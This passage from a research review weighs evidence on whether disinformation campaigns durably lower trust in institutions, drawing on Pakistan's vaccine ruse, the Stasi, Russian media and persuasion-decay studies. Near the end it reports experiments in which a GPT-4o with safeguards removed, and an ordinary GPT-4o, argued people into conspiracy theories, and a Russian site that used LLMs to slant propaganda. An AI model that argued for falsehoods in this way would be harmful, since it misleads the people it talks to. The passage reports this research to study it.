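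The pattern is weak evidence. Four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, but the table has only seven rows, and only the two on Katyn rest on polls. Anyone filling in such a table already knows which stories lasted, and can nearly always find a grievance to match one that did. The feature "somebody still has a use for it" is especially easy to assign in hindsight. In 1962 a sensible observer might well have predicted that the Algiers story would be useful to anti-American politicians in France for years.

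## Whether campaigns lower trust in institutions

Fabricated stories may leave distrust behind even if most of them fade. The port town's distrustful neighbour never believed the story about the solvent, but the quarrel over it led him to ignore the health service, and in ten years he may not remember why. Thousands of forgotten stories could leave many people like him. To find out, researchers have to separate a campaign's effect on trust from the effects of everything else happening at the time.

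### Why a falling survey proves little

Suppose that trust in a country's health service falls from 75% to 65% over ten years in which a hostile state runs a campaign against it. In the same ten years, waiting lists double, a recession strains the hospitals and a minister resigns over a contract. Any of these could lower trust, and surveys measure only their combined effect. Researchers can't compare the country with an identical one that wasn't targeted, because no such country exists.

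Sponsors also choose their targets. If they prefer countries that are already in trouble, campaigns and falling trust will appear together even where nobody reads the material. The choice of targets can also hide damage. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied the Stasi's network of informers. When they compared only neighbouring East German counties, people from places with more informers were less trusting of strangers after reunification. Across all the counties in their data, people from places with more informers were slightly more trusting, possibly because the Stasi had recruited most heavily where people were more trusting to begin with.

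Another approach is to compare people within one country who saw false stories with those who didn't, but people remember poorly what they have seen. *Mistrust, Disinforming News, and Vote Choice* reports a survey of 989 Germans, questioned three times around the 2017 parliamentary election. The researchers showed respondents 19 false headlines that had circulated online and 14 that the researchers had made up. While 57.1% said they had come across at least one of the circulated headlines, 47.7% said the same of the made-up ones, which none of them could have seen. The larger number of circulated headlines also gave respondents more chances to misremember one. If every headline was equally likely to produce a false memory, false memory alone would lead just over 58% to report seeing a circulated headline. The answers therefore tell us almost nothing about who really saw which stories.

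The same survey found that people who had less trust in the news media and in politics were more likely to believe the false headlines. People who believed them also tended to move from the main governing party to the right-wing AfD. This fits Altay and Mercier's view that believing falsehoods is a symptom of distrust, but the pattern would look the same if false stories had caused the distrust. The researchers asked about beliefs and votes over two months, and most of the respondents' distrust was probably much older.

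Economists try to get round these problems with natural experiments, which are real events that exposed some people to a campaign and not others, for reasons unrelated to their views. They often analyse these events with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose 80% of people in the port town trusted the health service before the solvent story and 68% did a year later, a fall of 12 points. In an inland town whose newspaper never printed the story, trust fell by 7 points, from 70% to 63%. The inland fall is used to estimate the effect of everything that hit both towns, such as the waiting lists, so the estimated effect of the story is 12 − 7 = 5 points.

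The method assumes that without the story, trust in the port town would also have fallen by 7 points, though the two towns can start at different levels. Nobody can observe whether it would have, but researchers can check whether trust in the two towns moved together in earlier years. The method also misses any effect that the towns share. If the story reached the inland town by word of mouth and lowered trust in the health service there by 2 points, the true effect in the port town was 7 points and the estimate is too low.

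### Pakistan after the CIA's sham vaccination drive

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children there to confirm it. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers to vaccinate local children against hepatitis B. The workers did not know the real purpose, and it is still unclear whether they got a sample. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July *The Guardian* revealed the scheme.

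The Pakistani Taliban had claimed for years that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. They now added that vaccinators were American agents. A religious edict of June 2012 cited Afridi's case and warned that "polio agents could also be spies". The accusation was easy to picture because Pakistani children get most of their vaccines from teams who come to the door.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, used a large household survey to measure how the news affected vaccination. They compared children by date of birth and by district. Pakistani parents mostly decide about the polio vaccine in a baby's first three months, so the parents of children born after July 2011 decided after the news broke, while the parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly decided already. The researchers ranked districts by a coalition of Islamist parties' share of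 the 2008 vote, reasoning that supporters of those parties were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's messages. They counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card.

Vaccination fell by 23% to 39%, depending on the vaccine, in districts at the 90th percentile of support for the Islamist parties relative to those at the 10th. These are percentages of a low starting rate, since only 42% of the children in the sample had a card showing a first dose of polio vaccine. Each additional standard deviation of support for these parties went with a fall of 5.8 percentage points for the polio vaccine, and 5.4 points for both the measles vaccine and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

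High-support districts were not already falling behind among children born before the news, which is the most important check on the method. The researchers also looked at whether vaccinators had stopped coming. Official records showed no difference between districts in the number or size of vaccination drives, and the Taliban's campaign of killing health workers began only in July 2012, at the end of the study period. Parents seem to have changed their minds about other kinds of medical care too. In high-support districts they became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor, and more likely to use a traditional birth attendant, by 3.8 points for each standard deviation of support.

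A comparison between districts can't detect a loss of trust that every district shared. That shared loss may have been small here, because in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, children's vaccination rates at each age looked similar before and after the news. The 23% to 39% may therefore be close to the whole effect in the worst-affected districts, but it doesn't apply to Pakistan as a whole.

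The finding on disease is weaker. Each standard deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, roughly doubling the average. But the data cover only four years, including 2014, by which time militants had killed dozens of vaccinators. Some of those cases may have come from fear and interrupted vaccination drives. The data also exclude the worst-affected region, along the Afghan border.

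The study infers trust from vaccination rates instead of asking people about it. Refusing a free vaccine for a baby is arguably better evidence of distrust than a survey answer, because the family gives something up. Refusal can have other causes, and the researchers tested one of them, intimidation. Support for Islamist parties predicted the fall in vaccination even after they controlled for the number of violent incidents involving the Taliban in each district, so belief seems a better explanation than fear.

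### The Tuskegee disclosure

Americans learned in 1972 that their government had left Black men in the Tuskegee study untreated for syphilis. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2018) tried to measure how the news affected other Black men. They compared outcomes before and after the disclosure, between older Black men and other groups, and between places near the study's victims and places further away. The comparison by distance is meant to remove the effects of anything else that happened to all older Black men in the 1970s. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half, because men who no longer trusted doctors stopped going to them.

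An effect that large from a news story would be remarkable, and critics have attacked the third comparison in particular. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* points out that a circle drawn around Tuskegee covers almost exactly the Deep South, where Black men's health could have worsened for many other reasons. It also suggests that Black men may have seen doctors less because the medical system put obstacles in their way, which would produce the same figures without any change in trust.

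Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, re-examined the analysis for Econ Journal Watch, a journal of critical comments on economics research. He concluded that it rested on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods and gave no credible evidence that the disclosure raised Black men's mortality. He accepted that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have made Black people distrust doctors, so the disclosure may have lowered trust even if it didn't raise mortality.

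The University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust* describes later research on Covid-19 vaccination, which found more hesitancy closer to Tuskegee. To check that the result was not an accident of their method, the researchers repeated the analysis around Tulsa, Oklahoma, where a white mob attacked a Black district in 1921, and found no such pattern. The university attributes the difference to the US government having had no part in the Tulsa attack. The comparison is a useful test, but it doesn't answer the objection about the Deep South, because a pattern that follows the Deep South would also appear around Tuskegee but not around Tulsa, which is outside the region.

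The fair reading at present is that the year and a half should not be used as an estimate of what lost trust costs.

### Informers in East Germany

By the 1980s around one in a hundred East Germans was secretly reporting to the Stasi on colleagues, neighbours and friends. To measure how this affected trust, Lichter and colleagues compared people on opposite sides of district borders. The central government made all policy and the districts only carried it out, but each district's Stasi office decided how densely to recruit informers. People on either side of a border therefore lived under the same laws, often in similar towns, but with quite different numbers of informers around them.

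The researchers compared neighbouring counties across these borders, assigning people to the county where they lived in 1989 even if they had since moved. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, which is more than a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also lowered the share of people who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points, interest in politics by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and income by about 84 euros a month. In the 1920s and 1930s, the counties that later had more informers did not differ from the others in turnout, extremist voting or unemployment, so the differences probably arose under the Stasi.

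It is debatable how far these results apply to trust in institutions. The researchers treat voting and political engagement as signs of that trust, but people may skip an election because they are content or vote because they are furious. The clearest finding is about trust between citizens, which Kondratov and Johansson-Nogués call horizontal trust.

The Stasi ran disinformation campaigns abroad, but at home it spied on East Germans. From 1992 any of them could ask to read their own file. Districts with more informers had more requests per head, which suggests that people had some idea how closely the Stasi had watched them. Their distrust was based on real surveillance and came from about four decades of life under their own government, which had a kind of access to them that no foreign sponsor of disinformation has to a population.

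### Russian television across the Ukrainian border

*Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) provides the best evidence on propaganda without a betrayal. Russian analogue television spilled over the border into Ukraine, where the terrain gave some settlements a good signal and their neighbours none. People had not chosen where to live based on the signal, so the neighbours make a reasonable comparison group. The study uses local results and a survey of individual voters to examine Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, both held soon after President Yanukovych left office and Russia annexed Crimea.

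Russian television raised support for politicians opposed to the new Ukrainian government. The effect came from voters who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. Voters who already disliked Russia were either unmoved or turned further against it. The survey showed that viewers' attitudes had changed, so the broadcasts did more than bring existing supporters out to vote. This is a problem for Lanoszka's argument that audiences discount messages that obviously serve a foreign state, since some viewers evidently didn't, even though Russia had just annexed part of their country.

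It also shows that an average can hide opposite changes in different groups. Suppose the broadcasts raise the pro-Russian vote by 6 points among sympathisers and lower it by 3 points among everyone else. If 70% of voters are sympathisers, the overall pro-Russian vote rises by 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 3 = 3.3 points. If only a third are, the two changes cancel out. Similarly, a steady national figure for confidence in the courts could hide a fall in one part of the country and a rise in another. Lanoszka's Baltic figures may contain such a split, since Estonian speakers in Estonia had far more confidence in NATO than Russian speakers did. The Ukrainian result makes it seem more likely that Russian television contributed to that gap.

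Peisakhin and Rozenas measured votes and political attitudes, and did not ask whether viewers still believed their health service or election office. A vote against the government might reflect lost trust in it, or just a preference for the other side. The exposure was also unusually strong, because these were ordinary television channels that people could watch every evening during a crisis in which they badly wanted news. Most covert campaigns get far less attention.

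### Russian accounts in the 2016 American election

At least 32 million Americans could have seen posts from Russian-sponsored accounts on Twitter in the eight months before the 2016 election. A 2023 study by Eady and colleagues, summarised by Re: Russia, compared what respondents could have seen in their feeds with changes in their views on eight policy issues, such as the border wall with Mexico and tariffs on Chinese goods, and in how polarised they thought the country was. It found no measurable link between exposure and attitudes or votes.

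In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent received four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from American news media and 35 from politicians. But the top 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, and the top 10% accounted for 98%. If those proportions held in the final month, then out of every 100 users, one received about 280 Russian posts a day, the next nine averaged about 12 each, and the other ninety averaged roughly one every eleven days.

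Those ninety people saw almost none of the campaign's material, so no method would have found an effect on them. The study is therefore strong evidence that the campaign did not shift opinion across Twitter's American users, but much weaker evidence about what happens to people who see a great deal of such material. A survey of 1,500 users would include only about fifteen from the top 1% by exposure, and since the heaviest exposure was among strong Republicans, most of those fifteen would have had little room to move towards Donald Trump. Exposure was also not random, so the researchers had to compare people who differed in other ways.

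The study's outcomes, as Re: Russia describes them, did not include trust in institutions. Someone could keep the same opinion of tariffs and still come to think that the vote count was crooked. The study also covers only one platform over a few months, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users might have seen Kremlin-sponsored content. The study therefore neither supports nor contradicts the claim that Russian posts lowered Americans' trust over a decade.

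Re: Russia also reports research on pro-Kremlin bots and trolls inside Russia, which were most active in places where users already supported the government. The fake posts did not win new supporters, but they seem to have demoralised opponents by making the government look more popular than it was. If so, they damaged people's understanding of one another's views. Eady and colleagues looked for a related effect by asking about polarisation and found none, though few of their respondents had seen enough posts to change their picture of the country.

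### Whether people start to doubt true news

A campaign could also lower trust indirectly, by making people suspicious of everything they read. Experiments test this better than surveys do, because the researchers decide who sees what.

Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian varied the share of false headlines that Americans saw, from 17% to 83%, in two online experiments with 2,735 participants. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards but, at least within one session, rated the accuracy of individual headlines no differently. The drop in trust is awkward for sceptics about misinformation's effects, of whom Altay is a prominent one. The unchanged accuracy ratings are a problem for the other side, because the resident in the earlier calculation should discount each report as fabrications multiply.

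Warnings seem to affect belief in true reports more, depending on how they are worded. In 2020 Katherine Clayton and colleagues found, as Pennycook and colleagues had, that warnings on individual false headlines did not change belief in true ones. But a general warning about misleading stories on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues reported three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, tips on spotting false news and media coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in both false and true claims.

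Small losses of this kind can matter because most of what people read is true. Suppose a reader meets 98 true reports and 2 false ones in a week, and a general warning makes her 3 percentage points less likely to believe a true report and 15 points less likely to believe a false one. She then wrongly rejects about three more true reports that week (98 × 0.03) and correctly rejects about 0.3 more false ones (2 × 0.15). Although the warning lowers her belief in false reports five times as much, it leads her to reject roughly ten more true reports for each additional false one. Labels on only the false reports would have lowered her belief in them without making her doubt the true ones.

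These experiments last minutes, and rating a headline as less accurate is very different from ignoring a notice to boil water. The experiments support the sceptics' point that alarm can itself do some of the damage, but they don't show how much of any national decline in trust is due to alarm.

### A lie alone and a lie built on a real betrayal

| Case | Real betrayal behind it | Closest measure of trust | Result |
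|---|---|---|---|
| CIA ruse and Taliban propaganda | Yes | Vaccination of babies | Large fall |
| Tuskegee disclosure | Yes | Black men's use of doctors and mortality | Worse, but disputed |
| Stasi informers | Yes | Trust in strangers, political participation | Lower |
| Russian television in Ukraine | No | Votes and political attitudes | Sympathisers moved towards Russia |
| Russian accounts on Twitter, 2016 | No | Policy opinions, votes | No measurable link |

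In the table's two cases without a betrayal, the researchers measured something other than trust in institutions, so the table can't show whether lies alone lower it. Nobody has yet measured, outside a laboratory, how a completely fabricated claim affects trust in an institution with a clean record, which was the situation in the port town. The cases with a betrayal also differ from the others in how long the exposure lasted and who was responsible for it.

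Pakistan is the most useful case because a true story and false ones spread there together, and the evidence gives some idea of what each contributed. Mainstream newspapers and television reported the ruse widely and generally defended vaccines. If the true story had done most of the harm, vaccination should have fallen furthest where people followed those outlets. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that it fell furthest where people got their news from religious leaders, family and other informal sources, and where more people both relied on religious leaders for news and supported the Taliban. They infer that the propaganda mattered. The evidence is suggestive at best, because their data on news habits date from 2013, after the story broke, and true stories also spread by word of mouth.

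The difference between boys and girls is more informative. The true story, that a vaccination team had been working for the CIA, gave parents no more reason to keep daughters from the vaccinators than sons, but the Taliban also spread false rumours that the vaccines would sterilise Muslim children, especially girls. For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, polio vaccination fell by about 4.5 points among boys and 7.3 points among girls. If the spying alone affected parents' decisions about sons and daughters equally, the extra 2.8 points is a rough minimum for the effect of the rumours. That estimate could be too high if families that lose confidence in medicine tend to stop seeking care for their daughters first.

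The Taliban's campaign of false claims about vaccination goes back to the early 2000s, long before the ruse, according to a summary of the research published by the Cato Institute. Yet among children born in the year or so before July 2011, the vaccination gap between high-support and low-support districts was not widening, so the rumours were not making things steadily worse. They may already have lowered vaccination by a constant amount, which the method would treat as an ordinary difference between districts. After the true story came out, the gap widened quickly. The summary attributes the damage to the rumours and the disclosure together, because the disclosure made the old rumours credible and so they spread further.

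Trust is also harder to repair when the betrayal was real, because it can't be disproved. The port town's health service could at least try to prove that the memo was a forgery. Pakistan's health authorities could not do the same, because the ruse had happened. They could only show that the other claims were false, and from mid-2012 vaccinators tried to do so by enlisting religious leaders and carrying videos that said vaccines were safe and lawful in Islam. Like the port town's health service, the authorities were not to blame as an institution, since Afridi had worked without their knowledge or consent.

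Behaving well may not be enough to protect an institution's reputation, because others can exploit the trust people place in it. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American public health schools wrote to President Obama to protest against using vaccination programmes for espionage, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to do it again. The pledge covered only the use of vaccination as a cover for spying, and it did not stop the Pentagon from running its campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines in 2020. Anyone who wants to persuade Filipinos that foreigners lie to them about vaccines can now cite that campaign as a real example.

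## How fast false beliefs and lost trust fade

Whether a small monthly loss of trust matters depends mostly on how quickly people get over it. Suppose a hostile campaign lowers the share of people in the port town who trust the health service by e percentage points each month, and a share d of the existing damage disappears each month. Then:

damage this month = (1 − d) × damage last month + e

The damage grows until the amount that fades each month equals the amount the campaign adds. That happens when d × damage = e, so the damage levels off at e/d. If the campaign adds one point a month, the model gives these results:

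| Share that fades each month (d) | Damage after one month | After a year | Level it settles at | Time for half to go once the campaign stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 2 points | 2 points | 1 month |
| 20% | 1 point | 4.7 points | 5 points | 3 months |
| 5% | 1 point | 9.2 points | 20 points | 13.5 months |

The three campaigns look the same after one month, so a researcher who stopped measuring then could not tell which of them would eventually lead a fifth of the town to stop trusting the service. The sponsor's costs also depend on d. If d is 50%, the sponsor has to keep paying to maintain the damage, but if d is 5%, it can stop for a year and more than half of the damage will remain.

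The numbers are illustrative, and real campaigns break the model's assumptions. The model assumes that a campaign does the same damage every month, but Hassan and Barber found that each further repetition adds less to belief, and a sponsor eventually runs out of new people to reach. The model therefore probably overstates what a long campaign does to a fixed audience. It also assumes that nobody else repeats the story after the sponsor stops, so it understates the damage where local people spread the story themselves. Finally, it assumes that d is the same for everyone and constant over time, which is wrong at least for advertising.

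### What Nazi schooling left behind

The best evidence that false beliefs can fade very slowly comes from Germany. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used a national survey that asked about attitudes to Jews in 1996 and 2006. They analysed 5,300 people, all with German parents and grandparents, in 264 towns and cities. They counted a person as a committed antisemite if that person gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims for money.

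About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed antisemites by this definition, compared with roughly 3% of those born after 1950. The rate was also more than double the rate among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s. With education, sex and several other differences taken into account, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed antisemites. Their views were also more hostile on average.

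People born in the 1920s spent longer in Nazi schools, so they should show at least as large an effect. Their average views were more hostile, but the men among them were no more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and were killed. In support, they show that fewer men of that generation survived into the sample in places with more antisemitic activity. Their explanation is plausible, but they needed it to account for a result that didn't fit. Schooling also doesn't easily explain the views of the youngest people in the 1930s group, since a child born in 1939 was at most six when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth reply that children pick up prejudice against other groups before they start school.

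The survey can't give a decay rate, because it has no measure of these people's views in 1945, but it does set an upper limit on the rate. Suppose every child of this generation had been a committed antisemite when the regime fell, which would put their share of committed antisemites about 96 points above everyone else's. The gap would have had to halve about every fourteen years, or shrink by roughly 0.4% a month, to reach 5.8 points by 2001, midway between the two surveys. The true gap in 1945 was surely smaller, so it closed more slowly than that.

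Some of these beliefs may have lasted because family and neighbours kept reinforcing them. In towns where the 1930s generation was most extreme, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were also more antisemitic than the towns' earlier history would predict, though they had never attended Nazi schools.

Voigtländer and Voth think schools mattered more than radio or film. They compared towns by the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head, and none of these predicted how much more antisemitic the 1930s generation was. Schooling and the Hitler Youth were compulsory everywhere, so the researchers could not compare towns with and without them. They credit the schools by elimination, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

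Being born in the 1930s had a larger effect where antisemitism was already common. It raised a person's chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4 percentage points where antisemitic parties had won no votes between 1890 and 1912, and by about 8 points where they had won 10% of the vote. This pattern makes it less likely that wartime hardship explains the whole gap, since there is no obvious reason bombing and hunger would have increased children's antisemitism more in districts that had voted for antisemites forty years earlier.

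A foreign sponsor of disinformation can't indoctrinate people the way Nazi Germany indoctrinated its children. Voigtländer and Voth (2015) describe in *Taught to hate* an arithmetic exercise that called Jews "aliens" and asked pupils to work out their percentage of the population. Children heard this kind of message for years from their teachers and in the Hitler Youth, whose handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to race. The state also silenced people who might have told them otherwise. An adult who reads an article whose state source is hidden usually spends a minute or two on it, reads many other articles, and can check other sources. The Soviet account of the Katyn massacre, which the state protected at home for almost fifty years, is a closer parallel to Nazi indoctrination than any covert campaign abroad.

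### Advertisements and single messages

Persuasion usually fades much faster than this. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly chose when the Texas governor's television advertisements would start in 18 of the state's media markets in January 2006, and interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. The governor's standing was 4.73 points better in weeks when the advertisements ran. One week later the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

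Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated that advertisements in the 2000 American presidential election lost half their effect in about four days, and that those in the 2006 races for governor and Congress did so in one or two. Most of the presidential advertisements' effect faded quickly, but a small part lasted at least six weeks. Hill and colleagues attribute this pattern to two ways of forming an opinion. Most people judge a candidate by whatever they remember when asked, while a minority adjust a running opinion as each message arrives and keep that opinion after forgetting the message.

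Repeating a message makes its effect last longer, but only for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, an experiment on climate change with 2,588 people, compared one message with three. After a week, 32% of the effect of a single message remained, compared with 83% of the effect of three. After eight weeks, repetition no longer made a difference, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded.

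Longer arguments can have more lasting effects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, showed people one of five real opinion pieces. The pieces moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and much of the effect remained a month later.

Conversations with AI have shifted opinions more than most advertisements have, but these shifts fade too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political question with an LLM that argued for one side, and 36% to 42% of the effect on their opinions remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up of 2,782 participants a median of ten months after similar conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and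 the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The model can turn these results into ceilings for a campaign that adds one point a month, if the average loss is treated as a constant d:

| Exposure | What was left | Average loss per month | Level the damage would settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements, Texas | Nothing after a week | All of it | 1 point |
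| Messages about climate change | 6–8% after eight weeks | About 77% | 1.3 points |
| Conversation with an AI, 2025 study | 36–42% after a month | About 60% | 1.6 points |
| Conversation with an AI, 2026 study | 14% after ten months | About 18% | 5.6 points |
| Nazi schooling | A 5.8-point gap after about 56 years | At most 0.4% | No practical ceiling |

The two AI studies used different models and questions, but their rates probably differ so much mainly because fading slows over time. If 60% of the remaining effect had disappeared every month, nothing measurable would have been left after ten months.

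This slowing matters a great deal for how much damage accumulates. Suppose disinformation does 1 point of damage each month, and nine-tenths of that damage fades at 90% a month while the other tenth fades at 1% a month. The fast-fading part levels off at 0.9/0.9 = 1 point and the slow-fading part at 0.1/0.01 = 10 points, though the slow part takes nearly six years to get halfway there. A researcher who returned after one month would find that 81% of the effect had gone and, by assuming a constant rate, would predict a ceiling of about 1.2 points instead of 11. So the short studies that make persuasion look harmless could be right about nearly all of the effect and still miss the part that accumulates. They could also be right about all of it, if no part of the effect fades slowly.

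Most of this research measures opinions about candidates and policies, and much less of it measures trust. Hill and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Mutz and Reeves in which watching rude television debates lowered people's political trust, but their trust had returned to its earlier level by a follow-up survey. East Germans from counties with many Stasi informers, by contrast, were still less trusting of strangers after reunification. These results don't conflict, because an hour of rude television is very different from decades of being spied on. Exposure to a disinformation campaign falls somewhere between the two, and for people who see little of it, it is probably much closer to watching the debates.

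### Claims that people know are false

A false claim can go on affecting people after they have accepted that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment, in which people read ten to fifteen short statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. Early on, they read that carelessly stored flammable liquids were to blame, and later they read a retraction. When asked what could have caused the explosions in the fire, many still mention the liquids, including some who remember the retraction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that a correction usually makes people rely on the claim less, but often still more than people who never read the claim.

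The usual explanation is that the claim and its correction both stay in memory, and people can recall one without the other. According to *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, someone who remembers a claim but not its source or correction may judge its truth only by how familiar it feels.

Corrections also fade. *You don't have to tell a story!*, a preregistered study, found that corrections worked less well after a delay, and scores on a memory test fell from 81% to 62%. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* also found that corrections weakened after a week, though they never made people believe the false claim more. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, belief in corrected false headlines rose again after a delay but stayed below belief in uncorrected headlines. The corrections that lasted best gave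 both the false detail and the true one. The port town's health service would therefore do better to say "it was shellfish, not solvent" than to say only that the solvent story is false.

People forget corrections as well as false stories. If they forget the correction faster, belief in the story can rise again without anyone repeating it. This may partly explain why exposing a forgery once, as officials often did in the 1980s, did not always end its influence.

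The port town's distrustful neighbour is closer to what Thorson, a political communication researcher, calls "belief echoes". In three experiments, she found that negative political claims kept affecting people's attitudes after being discredited, even when the correction came immediately. Participants no longer believed the claims, so a survey measuring only belief in them would have shown no damage.

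These experiments mostly use fictional stories about fires and isolated headlines, and typically last about a week at most. They show that correction often fails to remove all of a claim's influence, but not that the remaining influence lasts for years.

### AI conversations that lower or raise conspiracy belief

Some of the most encouraging evidence on false beliefs comes from conversations with AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, using evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it. According to the corrected data released in 2026, the main analyses covered 2,044 believers. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The follow-up data came only from the first of the two experiments, which had 748 participants,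 including people who discussed an unrelated topic with the AI.

Later work explains the fall in belief better than its durability. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 people that removed possible causes one at a time. Shorter replies, a single message instead of a conversation, and a warning that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially. The experiments measured belief straight afterwards, so they don't show which kinds of conversation have lasting effects. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) tested durability by comparing an AI tutor with textbook passages that corrected common myths. The tutor worked better at first, but its advantage had shrunk after two months, though both groups still did better than people who had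 received neither.

The same models can also persuade people of conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for or against it. The first used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the gap between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o changed beliefs almost as much in both directions. Telling it to use only accurate information cut the rise to 4.6 points and left the fall at 11. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the theories.

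A sponsor would not give its chatbot that instruction, and can choose a model that doesn't refuse. But the damage in the experiments was also easy to undo. After the first experiment, the AI told participants that it had misled them and rebutted its own false claims, and their belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level.

The experiments can't give a decay rate, because the researchers had to correct the falsehoods at once. Nobody knows how much of the 13.6 points would have survived two months, let alone ten years. It would be risky to assume that planted beliefs last as long as corrected ones. Someone who gives up a false theory may keep coming across evidence that supports the change, while someone talked into one may come across evidence against it or join a group that reinforces it.

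### Few studies last longer than a few months

Before Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, the longest follow-ups of persuasion by conversational AI were at one and two months. One obstacle to longer follow-ups is that participants drop out; Coppock and colleagues had lost about 31% of theirs after thirty days.

Effects also become too small to detect as they fade. The 1.9-point effect that remained after ten months had an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3 points. Detecting a 0.3-point effect with the same confidence would take about forty times as many people, or more than 100,000.

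Testing whether effects add up is even harder. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with news stories and clips from partisan channels, in which some effects lasted more than a week. The first experiment, which began with 7,385 people, was also meant to test whether a second story added to the effect of the first. The researchers concluded that a reliable test would need too many participants to be practical, and dropped the question from the other two experiments.

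## Whether AI adds influence or only volume

When a campaign's effects fade, its sponsor has to keep publishing to maintain them, and AI makes that cheap. AI adds influence only if more people see the material or if it affects each of them more. Experiments show that AI can persuade people who agree to read its text or talk to it. The evidence that AI has brought state campaigns more readers is much weaker.

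### A Russian-backed news site before and after AI

DCWeekly looked like an American news site, with a professional template, invented journalists and a constant supply of new articles. A Russian operation used it to launder more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

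Researchers can identify the date when the operators started using AI, so they can compare the same campaign with and without it. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the outlet. After that the wording was original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere, now mainly by Fox News and Russian state media. The operators sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, which described the slant they had asked for, such as a cynical tone towards NATO. They also used a model to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

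Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because the operators had cut back sharply in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have exaggerated the gain.

The site's subjects changed too. Before the switch, the operators relied on a few sources that already had the slant they wanted. With AI, they could add that slant to mainstream articles. Between June and October, a classifier's average confidence that an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and for crime it rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, but both increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The variety of topics within articles also rose, from 0.29 to 0.45 on an entropy measure that is zero for an article on a single topic. This is only indirect evidence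 that the site as a whole covered more subjects.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that the site published before the switch and ten that it published after. People who read either kind agreed with the article's main claim substantially more than people who had not read it. The earlier, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

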